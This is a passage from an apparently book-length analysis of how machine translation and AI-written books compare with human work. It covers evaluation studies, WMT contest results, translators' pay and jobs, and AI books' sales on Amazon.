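Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, gave Microsoft's published translations to two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who were bilingual but had no translation qualifications. All five read the sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences in view, and ranked three English versions of each: the human one, Microsoft's and Google's. TrueSkill, a method that rates competitors by who beats whom, turned the rankings into scores.

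For text first written in Chinese, the professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's, a significant lead. The researchers rated it only 0.38 points ahead, a difference that could have been due to chance, even though they made more comparisons (2,088 against 1,785). Both groups rated Google far behind. The untrained judges could see a large difference in quality but could not reliably detect a small one.

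The choice of texts had also helped Microsoft's system. Half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for an earlier competition. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose and so easier for a machine to translate, and on these sentences Microsoft's system scored slightly higher than the human translators. Toral and colleagues then reanalysed the crowd workers' scores. On text first written in Chinese, the human translations led by about 5 points out of 100, a significant difference when those sentences were analysed alone. So the crowd workers had noticed some of the difference, but the easier half of the test hid it in the combined scores.

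Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professionals as judges, and each assessed both single sentences and whole news articles. Four judges saw the Chinese original and chose the more accurate of two translations, one human and one from Microsoft's system. Four others, native English speakers, saw only the translations and chose the one in better English.

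| What the professionals compared | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The preference for human work was significant in every row but the first. These judges had nearly 14 years' experience on average, yet on single sentences they could not tell that the human version was more accurate. Some errors were visible only in context. One article described a phone app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". Microsoft's system gave the app three names in six sentences, and one of those names changed WeChat to Twitter. Each name might seem correct on its own, but a reader of the whole article would think it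 was about three apps.

Two years later, the joint article *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combined the two tests and added a count of errors. A bilingual member of the team checked 150 sentences in each version without knowing who or what had translated them, and found at least one error in 81 of the human's sentences and 118 of the machine's. In one passage, the machine named a Hong Kong festival correctly in one sentence and called it the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

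Human translations also varied in quality. The 2020 article tested a second professional translation, which a native speaker of English had edited to read more smoothly. This version left out part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine and 22 for the first human version. Professional judges did not find it significantly more accurate than the machine's. Evidently, an editor who smooths the English without checking it against the Chinese can lose much of what made the human translation better.

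The article's five recommendations follow from these results. Evaluators should be professional translators, read whole documents, and judge the quality of the language as well as the accuracy. The source texts should be originals, and the human translation used for comparison should not be heavily edited for style alone. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose annual contest had supplied the test sentences, adopted two of these practices in 2019, showing judges the context and using only original texts. An English-to-Czech system that had beaten human translators under the old rules in 2018 then lost to them, by the widest margin when judges scored whole documents.

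Researchers had already seen that crowd workers were lenient. In 2017 Castilho and colleagues compared them with professionals on machine translations of online courses from English into 11 languages, including Chinese, Greek and Polish. According to Toral and colleagues' summary, the crowd workers gave higher marks for accuracy and fluency in every language, and made very few corrections when post-editing. Castilho and colleagues suggested that untrained people miss subtle differences and accept translations they would find hard to improve. Pay may also have contributed, since workers paid a fixed sum per task earn more for their time if they leave doubtful sentences alone.

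### Marking each error

A single score doesn't show what the judge disliked. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professionals to mark individual errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater reads the translation beside the original, highlights up to five errors in each segment (usually a sentence), and labels each error by type, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and by severity. A major error, which could mislead the reader, carries a penalty of 5 points. A minor error, which a reader would notice without being misled, carries a penalty of 1 point, or 0.1 if it is only punctuation. Matters of taste carry no penalty, and a segment too garbled to mark carries a penalty of 25.

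Take an invented German notice saying that a museum will open its new wing on 3 May and that children get in free. A machine translates it as "The museum opens its new wing on 3 March, and entry is for children free ." A rater might mark it like this:

| Highlighted words | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| is for children free | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
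| Space before the full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 6.1. Each segment's score is the average of three raters' totals. If a second rater agreed but the third considered the word order a major error, the sentence would score 7.4. Somebody who knows no German can spot the errors worth 1.1 points, but not the wrong date, which adds the other 5 points.

Freitag and colleagues applied the method to translations from the 2020 WMT contest. From English into German, two ordinary human translations averaged 0.8 error points per segment, and the machine translations averaged 2.4. From Chinese into English, the averages were 3.5 and 5.3. Human translators added more words with no basis in the original, and they also left more out when translating from Chinese. But the machines made many more mistranslations, which accounted for most of the gap. Veblen's suspicion that trained judges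 merely reward signs of expense therefore hardly applies here, because whether a date or name is wrong doesn't depend on the judge's taste.

The same study gives the cleanest comparison of judges. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals scored the same translations from 0 to 6, with the same instructions. For English into German, the crowd workers scored the best human translation 0.2 points above the best machine translation, while the professionals scored it 1.2 points above. For translations from Chinese, the crowd workers gave a machine translation the highest score, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation. Each segment received three scores from professionals and one from crowd workers, which would make the professionals' averages steadier but would not by itself widen the gap.

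Linguists made one of the German translations deliberately free by rewording an existing version as much as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures. Crowd workers ranked it fifth out of ten, behind two machines, and the researchers and translators who judged the original contest ranked it last. The professionals ranked it third, above all seven machines, whether they gave simple scores or marked errors. Freitag and colleagues think untrained judges favour literal translations because these are easier to check. If so, a translator who rephrases a sentence to make it better German will lose marks, and translators who depend on such judges for work may learn to write more like machines.

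Software could partly replace the untrained judges. Many automatic metrics, most of which score a translation by comparing it with a human reference, matched the professionals' ranking of machine systems better than the contest's human judges did. But the metrics could not rank human translations correctly. From English into German, their average agreement with the professionals was 0.64 when only machine systems were ranked, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It fell to 0.12 when human translations were included.

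### How much depended on the judges

The size of the gap between professional translators and the best machines depended heavily on the judges' training. This matters for the fourth link in the chain, the loss of judgement, because a developer who used only cheap judges could have concluded in good faith that the gap had closed. Developers face the same choice of judges when they hire crowd raters to help train AI systems.

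Judges' training mattered most when the machine translated well. In 2017, anyone bilingual could see that Google Translate was worse than a professional. Microsoft's system was also worse, but only translators could see this reliably, preferably when judging whole articles. As machines improve, the remaining errors become harder to find, so judges need more skill at a time when fewer people may be earning a living from translation.

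Skilled judges were not especially expensive to hire. According to the standard guidance for MQM, three raters cost roughly a dollar per segment, though the cost varies widely. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 single ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. At that rate, the ratings would cost roughly $320 and $1,240 per system, a small sum for a company that develops translation software. Developers used cheaper judges partly because studies of older, worse systems had found such judges good enough.

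The tests do not show how the professionals acquired their ability. They may have learned it by translating, or people who are already good at judging language may be more likely to become translators. None of the tests included people who had trained to judge translations but had never produced them. Testing such people would give the best evidence on whether the skill can survive if the profession disappears.

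Most of the re-tests were also small. Toral and colleagues used two professionals, the 2018 comparison of sentences and articles used four for each question, and one person counted the errors in the 2020 re-test. All three used Chinese-to-English news. The Google study was much larger, with over 100,000 marked segments, but relied on six MQM raters for each language pair. The systems tested were built between 2017 and 2020, and human translations have had a less clear lead in tests since 2024.

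Professionals often disagreed with one another. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.25 for Toral and colleagues' two professionals, and between 0.13 and 0.32 in the comparison of sentences and articles. MQM raters agreed more closely, at 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). Some MQM raters were also much stricter than others. For Chinese to English, the harshest gave 26 per cent more penalty points than average and the most lenient 29 per cent fewer. But each rater marked all ten versions of the same texts, so a rater's general strictness would affect human and machine translations alike.

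Translators also had an interest in the result, since they earn their living from being better than machines. The tests hid who had made each translation, but an experienced translator may recognise machine output. Some of the evidence counts against favouritism. The Google team had a commercial reason to want the opposite result and still put human translators well ahead. The professionals in Toral and colleagues' test also marked down bad human work. One sentence described an industrial loft in downtown Los Angeles ("DTLA") after a cosy makeover. The human translator wrote, "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", and both professionals preferred the machine's version.

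## 2022 to 2026: translation after large language models

The tests up to 2021 compared translators with software that only translated. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, general-purpose large language models have taken over much of that work. They can read a whole document before translating it, which should prevent errors such as giving one phone app three names. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside teams in that year's WMT translation contest used a language model. The organisers also tried commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which translated the main test, more than a million words across some thirty language pairs, for about $32.

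### Where human translations rank

In some language pairs, WMT's raters mark errors in both the machine entries and the human reference, the translation used as the standard for comparison. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, used these MQM markings to find where the human reference ranked each year. Two of the contests had two human references.

| Year | Languages | Rank of human reference | Its segments with a marked error |
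|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
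| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human translation came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Error rates are a poor guide to rank. The Chinese reference of 2022 won with errors in 86 per cent of its segments, while the Spanish reference of 2024 came eighth with errors in 19 per cent. The 86 per cent figure is probably inflated, because three raters marked that text and three people will find more errors than one.

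The contest's wider results are less stark. The organisers put translations in the same cluster when their scores don't reliably separate them. In 2024 the human translation was in the top cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs, according to Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. In 2025, when the organisers deliberately chose difficult texts, it was in the top cluster for 6 of 15. Its position varied a great deal by language. It was alone at the top for translation into Icelandic, 20 points out of 100 ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best machine overall, but in the fourth cluster for translation into Serbian.

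The 2025 judges also varied in training, which seems to matter as much as it did in the earlier tests with crowd workers and professionals. Kocmi and colleagues list both the judges and the human version's position for 13 language pairs. The human version was in the top cluster in five of the six pairs judged mostly by professional translators, but in only one of the seven judged by paid online workers or by linguists, researchers and students at a university. The judges' training may not be the cause, since the languages and the agencies that supplied the human translations also differed. Still, fewer than half of the 15 pairs had mostly professional judges, which matters when "6 of 15" is quoted as the score between people and machines.

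In 2026 human translation came first again. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recomputed the ranking from about 102,000 judgements that WMT released, and human translation from scratch had the highest average score of 44 entries. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's version, came eighth if every segment counted equally and second if every document did. Raters marked fewer errors per segment in the post-edited work (0.81, against 1.22 for translation from scratch) but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). We would expect this if the machine produced tidy prose and its editors missed some of its serious mistakes. An AI judge in the same contest ranked the post-edited work first or second in every language pair and translation from scratch in the middle of the table, according to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*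 (2026).

Human translations' first place in 2026 doesn't show that translators have regained a general lead. Only 6 of the 16 language pairs in the analysis had human versions. Three of those were English into Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where human translations had also reached the top cluster in 2025. The raters also saw partly different texts for different entries, so an entry's average can be high because its texts were easy.

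### Better machines or a poor yardstick

A human reference translation can fall in the rankings because machines have overtaken good translators or because the contest bought poor translations. The records contain signs that both have happened.

WMT buys its reference translations from professional agencies, which work to a written brief. In 2025 a different sponsor paid for each language pair, so several agencies did the work, and Kocmi and colleagues think this may explain some of the variation between languages. The references are ordinary commercial work, so they are weak evidence of what the best translators in each language could do with more time.

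The Chinese-to-English reference of 2023 is the clearest sign that some human references are a poor standard for judging machines. It ranked 12th of 16, while the human references for both other language pairs came first that year. Better machines would not explain this difference. The two German references of 2024 also finished three places apart. Two machine entries ranked between them, so whether those machines had outperformed a human translator depended on which reference was used for comparison.

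The German results are also the best sign that the machines improved. The human reference translation ranked first in 2022 and 2023, then fell to sixth and ninth in 2024, even though a smaller share of its segments had a marked error than in 2023. This comparison is rough because raters, guidelines and texts change every year, but it doesn't suggest that the German translators had become worse.

By 2024, machine translation was probably better than much of the commercial human translation between major languages. The first step in the argument, that the cheap product is worse, no longer reliably holds there. It may still hold against the best translators, whose work is the relevant comparison. A study could test this by commissioning several human translations of each text, some from an agency at its usual rate and some from translators whom their colleagues rate highly, with as much time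 as they want. Comparing the machine's version with both groups would help show whether it surpasses the best translators or only the usual commercial standard.

A flawed reference translation also distorts comparisons between translation systems, because many scoring programs reward a translation for resembling the reference. Kim and colleagues took sound reference translations and replaced the names in them with other names, a small mistake of a kind that real references contain. They then ranked nine translation systems against both the sound and the altered versions. With the simplest scoring program, which counts shared runs of letters, up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. With better programs, one to three pairs did.

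WMT has since changed how it makes its references. For 2026, it announced a new brief for translators, encouraged them to post-edit machine output, and planned no human references for many language pairs (WMT, 2026). In a separate call for scoring programs, WMT (2026) told entrants that any references they received would be machine output, either post-edited by people or selected and checked by software.

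Kanojia and colleagues built automatic references, known as pseudo-references. Seven AI models translated 3,277 documents, three scoring programs rated the results, and software chose the best version of each document. At first it chose 145 translations in the wrong language. Most were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, and the scoring programs had rated some of them above every correct translation. Anyone who reads Kazakh would have noticed the Kazakh errors at once. The team fixed the problem by adding a language check.

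The finished pseudo-references worked about as well as human translations for ranking translation systems, even though raters scored them lower. Kanojia and colleagues used texts that also had a human translation from scratch, ranked thirty systems against each kind of reference, and compared the results with the human judges' ranking. Agreement was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human ones, where 1 means the same order. When raters scored the references themselves on the same segments, the human translations averaged 83.7 out of 100 and the pseudo-references 78.0.

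A machine-made reference is less suited to recognising translations that are better than itself. When a translator finds a better phrase than the machine's, the translation resembles the reference less, and a program that rewards resemblance will give it a lower score. This is a small version of the fifth link, in which the quality baseline itself comes from adequate work. WMT's human raters work from the original text rather than the reference, so the contest can still detect better translations as long as it pays for human raters.

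### Fifteen novels

Published novels are a stronger human benchmark than agency work, because a publisher has chosen the translator and edited the result. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, compared about the first 8,000 words of each of 15 published English translations with an AI version. The novels were recent works in French, Polish and Japanese, and the published translations came out in 2025 or 2026.

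To make the AI version good, one AI agent studied the original and wrote guidelines on tone and terminology, and a second translated it in short sections. Both reviewed the results for accuracy and style, and weak passages went back for revision. The agents' subscriptions cost $400 for the whole experiment.

The judges were 15 avid readers, who read between 12 and 120 books a year. Each judged two books, and every book had two readers. They read one version in full and rated it, did the same with the other, and then compared the two. After at least a day's break, they went through the same text side by side in passages of about 300 words, highlighting good and bad wording and choosing the better version.

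| Readers' judgement | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather continue with it, after reading both in full | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Preferred, passage by passage | 522 of 772 | 250 of 772 |
| Words highlighted as good, per 1,000 | 107.8 | 68.5 |
| Words highlighted as poor, per 1,000 | 42.9 | 100.7 |

Chance could explain the 19 out of 30, but not the 522 out of 772. The AI's work was also less even. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42 per cent of its passages, compared with 12 per cent of the human translators' passages. One sentence in the AI's version of a Polish novel read, "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing." The human translator wrote, "when your legs won't do what they're told to". A reader said the AI's meaning was clear enough but the human translation was far more natural.

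Readers' preference for the AI translation depended heavily on the book. They preferred its passages 4 per cent of the time for one novel and 88 per cent for another, whose two readers both liked it better than the published translation. Individual taste also mattered. After the long reading, the two readers of each book chose the same version for only 6 of the 15 books, fewer than expected by chance. They agreed more often about single passages, especially when both thought one version was much better.

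These were ordinary readers who could not check the English against the original, so the study provides no evidence about accuracy. The published translations were moderately better on the qualities that a buyer of novels can see. This difference appeared both when readers had the two texts in front of them and in the ratings they gave straight after reading each version, when they found the human translations significantly smoother and more acceptable as published books. But the AI versions were often good enough. Readers gave 54 per cent of them one of the top two ratings for willingness to keep reading, compared with 66 per cent of the human versions.

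After reading both versions, readers correctly identified the AI's in 17 of 30 cases, about what guessing would achieve. Some relied on supposed signs of AI, such as long dashes or an absence of swearing, which did not help. In 28 of the 30 cases, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. The study of AI-made pictures mentioned earlier found the same pattern, but neither result shows whether people like a work because they think a person made it or assume a person made it because they like it. Either way, a publisher who quietly switched to AI might receive few complaints, even from readers who enjoyed the book less.

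The publisher would not have found the problem by using software either. Ferstler and colleagues ran two widely used scoring programs and an AI judge designed for literary translation, and all three gave the AI's versions higher scores on average. In this case, readers with no training in translation noticed something that the automatic scores did not reflect.

AI probably translates best into English, because the models have seen more English than any other language. In a small follow-up, five native speakers compared AI and published translations of two books into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five identified the AI. In Polish, the AI used a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles" instead of the ordinary word for an obituary. With so few books and readers, the exact figures mean little, but the preference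 for human translation matches the large human lead in Icelandic at WMT.

### Paying people to correct the machine

Most translators don't work on novels, and many now spend their time on post-editing. The Financial Times describes agencies that stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch and began sending them machine translations to correct. One large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut their per-word rates by about half.

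A translator earned $225 for a 45-minute programme at the old rate and earns $67.50 at the new one. To earn the same per hour, they have to work more than three times as fast. Whether they can depends on how carefully they check the machine's output. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the newspaper that a thorough check means reading the original and the machine's version side by side, which is "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

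Suppose post-editing pays half the old translation rate per word. An editor who takes as long as a full translation would have taken earns half as much per hour as before. One who skims the text at three times that speed earns 50% more than before. Flat rates like these reward careless editors, and an agency that can't read both languages may not notice the difference. Good and bad editing fetch the same price, as good and bad used cars do in Akerlof's model, so the problem of hidden quality also affects the people who are supposed to catch the machine's errors.

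The newspaper's interviews suggest that adverse selection has begun. Many experienced translators said they refused post-editing work, and people with less skill and experience were taking it. Money was not the only reason. Petr Čermoch, who translates subtitles into Czech, said the job had lost everything he loved about it and become "boring and bland and lifeless". The interviews cannot show how many experienced translators have left or how much worse their replacements are, but they suggest that the job has changed more than the fall in pay indicates. Someone who translates from scratch has to work out what a sentence means and try several ways of putting it, whereas a post-editor starts with a machine translation and looks for faults in it.

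The Financial Times reports that more companies are also dropping the human check altogether because they are satisfied with the machine's output. *LocQE* (2026), a study of translation for software and other products, gives some idea of what they lose. Its judges preferred the version that human editors had finally approved 61 per cent of the time and the raw machine translation 14 per cent. The sample came from one organisation's files, and a preference doesn't show how much harm an error would have done.

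A company might reasonably drop the check even if it knew these figures, because correcting a slightly clumsy help page can cost more than the page loses in business. But it would need to know which pages could do real damage if wrong, such as those containing a dosage or a liability clause, and once it has no editors, it may find out only from its customers.

### Jobs and pay

Google Translate slowed the growth of the American translation profession, which has shrunk in the past five years. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of all US employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak. Their typical wages are consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. That period began before ChatGPT's release, so language models may not account for the whole fall.

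These figures cover only employees. Freelancers have probably done worse, since they have no long-term contracts to protect them. The Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, which tracks online freelance work, shows that new translation projects on the main marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Some clients may have hired translators elsewhere, but there is no obvious reason for so many to have done so at once.

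The fall in total employment is the clearest evidence so far for the third link, in which skilled makers leave, because it is harder to explain away than a fall in the number of photographers uploading to one site. It doesn't show who left, though. If they mostly did routine work, the loss of judgement could be small, but the accounts of experienced people refusing to post-edit suggest otherwise.

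### Who will train the next translators

The third link also requires that the people who leave train no successors. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of the province's professional association in November and December 2025. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 per cent were considering it, 52.8 per cent were not and 17.8 per cent were undecided. Respondents generally agreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and many reported losing work to AI.

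The survey also asked whether AI had changed respondents' willingness to supervise students on work placements. The question did not apply to most of them. Of the 48 who could take a student, 13 were no longer willing, 10 were less willing, 18 felt the same as before and 7 were more willing. Students on placements gain tacit knowledge of how an experienced translator decides that a sentence is wrong. If the profession is losing supervisors at close to this rate, the next generation will gain less of this knowledge even if enough students enrol.

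These numbers need some caution. Of about 2,750 people invited, 499 began the survey and 175 finished it. Translators who are worried about AI may have been keener to answer, while those who had already left were no longer on the mailing list. Respondents who are thinking of leaving may never do so. Almost all respondents work between English and French, which AI translates relatively well, so their experience may not apply to translators of languages such as Icelandic.

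The shortage of trainees is more serious because many translators are near the end of their careers and will need to be replaced. Nearly half of the Quebec respondents had worked as translators for 21 years or more, and only four out of 186 had two years' experience or less. In the annual European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), about 30 per cent of respondents had less than ten years' experience in 2023 and 25 per cent in 2024. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the 2025 and 2026 editions found a high average age in the industry and raised concerns about who would succeed those nearing retirement. Surveys of this kind may miss beginners who haven't yet joined an association.

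That supply seems to be falling. Bowker and Rodrigues report that fewer students are enrolling in translation programmes in Canada, but their source dates from 2023, too early to reflect much of the effect of language models. In the United States, Middlebury College plans to close the in-person graduate programmes of its institute in Monterey, California, a well-known school for translators and interpreters, citing financial reasons. The institute also teaches other subjects, such as international policy, so the closure does not directly measure demand for translators. It will still remove a place where people learn the trade from those who practise it.

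Translators who stay in the profession are trying to move towards work that machines do less well. In Quebec, they most often sustained their careers by specialising and taking further training. Law, finance and human resources were among the more common specialisms, and some respondents worked in health and medicine. Outside Quebec, according to the survey report, work in entertainment, the arts and culture is growing. That fits the novel readers' preference for human translations, but some publishers are trying AI-assisted translation. Ferstler and colleagues mention the largest Dutch trade publisher, which announced AI-assisted translations in 2024, and the Japanese publisher Shogakukan, which sells AI-assisted translations of light novels to readers in the United States and Canada.

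## 2022 to 2026: self-published books and readers of fiction

A publisher that sells AI-assisted translations still chooses the books and can edit them, but self-published books go on sale without that check. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers, who have to judge from the description, a short preview and other readers' ratings. Economists also use those ratings to study how readers respond to unlabelled AI books.

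### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025. More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, and readers used those books less than others. The paper is the latest revision of a working paper, and the details are in the May version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026).

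Monthly e-book releases rose from about 100,000 to more than 300,000. Reimers and Waldfogel ran the first 1,000 words of 48,193 books through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but found it in 30 per cent of new books in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and more than 60 per cent during 2025. The rise in releases supports these figures. If people had gone on releasing 100,000 books a month without AI, the other 200,000 would make up 67 per cent of the late-2025 total.

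The main measure of use was the number of ratings a book received, adjusted for its time on sale. Among books of the same category and month, those with AI text were expected to receive about 61 per cent fewer ratings after six years. Their average score was about 0.2 stars lower. Both gaps narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

Books containing AI text received fewer ratings than other books, largely because weaker authors were more likely to use AI. In eight narrow categories, AI text appeared in more than 40 per cent of books by authors who started after 2022, but in only about 10 per cent of those by established authors. The more successful an established author had been, the less likely their new books were to contain it. AI books released in 2023 received 89 per cent fewer ratings than other books, but only about 35 per cent fewer than books the same author wrote without AI.

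Established authors released more books while their output without AI stayed stable, so most of the extra books contained AI text. In stock photography, by contrast, AI images crowded out other work.

### How much readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated the change in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The estimate has shrunk since their first version, from January 2026, which did not use AI detection and suggested that AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from 1 May, gave about 5 per cent, or 10 per cent at the peak rate of release. The May revision compared all new books with those that contained no AI text, and put the gain at 0.4 per cent for 2023, 3.3 per cent for 2024 and 7.2 per cent for 2025. The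 latest revision's abstract gives no figure and says that AI raised the surplus "only modestly".

The gain is small because AI books attract few readers, and some of those readers would otherwise have read something else. When new books are a small part of everything people could spend their time and money on, the model used in the May revision comes down to

gain ≈ (1 − *a*)^−(1 − σ) − 1,

where *a* is AI books' share of the reading and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how readily readers swap one new book for another. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443. A gain of 7.2 per cent then implies that AI books had about 12 per cent of the readership of 2025's new books. If readers swap more readily (σ of 0.75), the gain is 3.2 per cent, and if they swap less readily (σ of 0.25), it is 9.8 per cent.

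The benefit also came from the middle of the market. In categories that grew faster, use rose for books ranked below each month's top 200 releases, but not for the top 200. The economics blog Conversable Economist describes this as a modest gain to society, provided that readers can easily ignore the bad books.

Star ratings may not be enough for that. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly non-fiction. Half of the critical reviews of the book that drew the most suspicion blamed AI, yet the book averaged 4.1 stars. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more than other critics about shallow content. They may have been wrong about the author, and some seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean formulaic. Still, a buyer who looked only at the stars would have missed their complaint.

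### Revenue from genre novels

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They had the full text of the books and daily sales figures from a large publisher. None of the novels disclosed whether it contained AI text. The table covers pre-orders and roughly the first three months on sale.

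| Share of the book flagged as AI | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books in the bottom row, which the study calls substantially AI, sold poorly given how many there were, and made up only 10 per cent of the best-selling twentieth. But their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026. A few sold very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 from about 80,000 copies in a year.

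The number of books selling at least one copy a quarter grew 19.2-fold over three years, while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. That figure exaggerates the change because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, and it grew from one quarter's releases to thirteen quarters' worth. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter and never used AI, the sample would have grown thirteenfold, and older books usually sell less than new ones.

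A fairer comparison measures books released in 2023 and in 2025 over the same period after release. On this measure, revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text it fell in seven, so the decline cannot be due only to weak AI books lowering the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text had arrived latest and was least common, and revenue per human-only book rose by 35 per cent.

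This evidence is observational: AI books were not randomly assigned to genres, which differ in many other ways. Romance readers may have cut their spending, or more human authors may have entered the market. One exception among eight genres is weak evidence that AI was the cause. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI books were already multiplying, before it fell. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that human-only books held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places where AI books were rarest and 63 per cent where they were most common, but part of that difference arises because human-only books made up a smaller share of the catalogue where AI books were common. A stronger test would need something like the stock-picture marketplace's rule, which let AI into some searches and kept it out of others.

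### How reliable the detection is

Both studies depend on Pangram to identify AI text. In the company's own tests, the version used on the novels wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of human texts and missed 0.14 per cent of AI texts. An independent comparison that Reimers and Waldfogel cite also found an earlier version nearly perfect on long and medium-length passages.

A low error rate can still add up over a whole novel, because the program examines a book in sections and a single flagged section removes it from the human-only group. If a novel has 200 sections and each has a 0.04 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 8 per cent of novels written entirely by humans would fall in the middle row of the table. Hardly any would pass the 25 per cent mark by chance. Raising that cut-off to 50 per cent makes little difference, with AI books then making up 15 per cent of titles and 7.1 per cent of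 revenue.

Errors are more likely when authors use AI in unusual ways. Reimers and Waldfogel checked only the opening, so they would miss a book whose AI text starts later. In the novels, any section not labelled as human-written counted as AI, which may include prose that a person wrote and a machine polished. Detectors may also miss the most skilful use of AI. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that leading detectors flagged 97 per cent of passages from ordinary AI models but only 3 per cent from a model trained on a particular author's books. Some successful novels in the human-only group could therefore be AI work, which would mean human authors are doing worse than the figures indicate.

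### Losing income to books that readers like less

Human authors can lose income even when readers prefer their work. In a hypothetical genre, readers spend $1 million a year on 1,000 human-written novels, an average of $1,000 each. Then 1,000 AI novels are published at the same price, and each attracts a fifth as many buyers as a human one. If total spending doesn't change, human novels now earn an average of $833 and AI novels $167, so the human authors have lost a sixth of their income.

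Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, may strengthen this effect, because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown book. In genres with more titles on the service, human-only books had a smaller lead over AI books. The difference was 8.5 percentage points of sales, though these genres may differ in other ways.

Both studies found that readers choose AI books less often on average, but they disagree about what has happened to human work. Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books held steady in number and use, and concluded that AI had not displaced established authors. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues found that human-only books earned less and lost top places. The studies disagree partly because Reimers and Waldfogel counted releases and ratings in every category of book, including those from traditional publishers, while the other study measured earnings in self-published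 genre fiction. These measures can diverge because an author can keep releasing books that each earn less.

Falling prices don't seem to explain the rest, because revenue from the genre novels grew faster than the number of copies sold. Human books did not receive fewer ratings, as they should have if AI books had taken many of their readers across the whole market. The damage may be confined to genres whose readers read many similar books. Measuring ratings and revenue for the same set of books would help settle this.

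Neither study shows that skilled authors are leaving, which the third link in the chain requires. A fall in average income doesn't prove it either. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2021) found that before AI, digital technology had raised creative workers' total earnings while their average earnings fell. Waldfogel could not determine how much of that fall was due to a change in who was working.

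### Trained writers and ordinary readers

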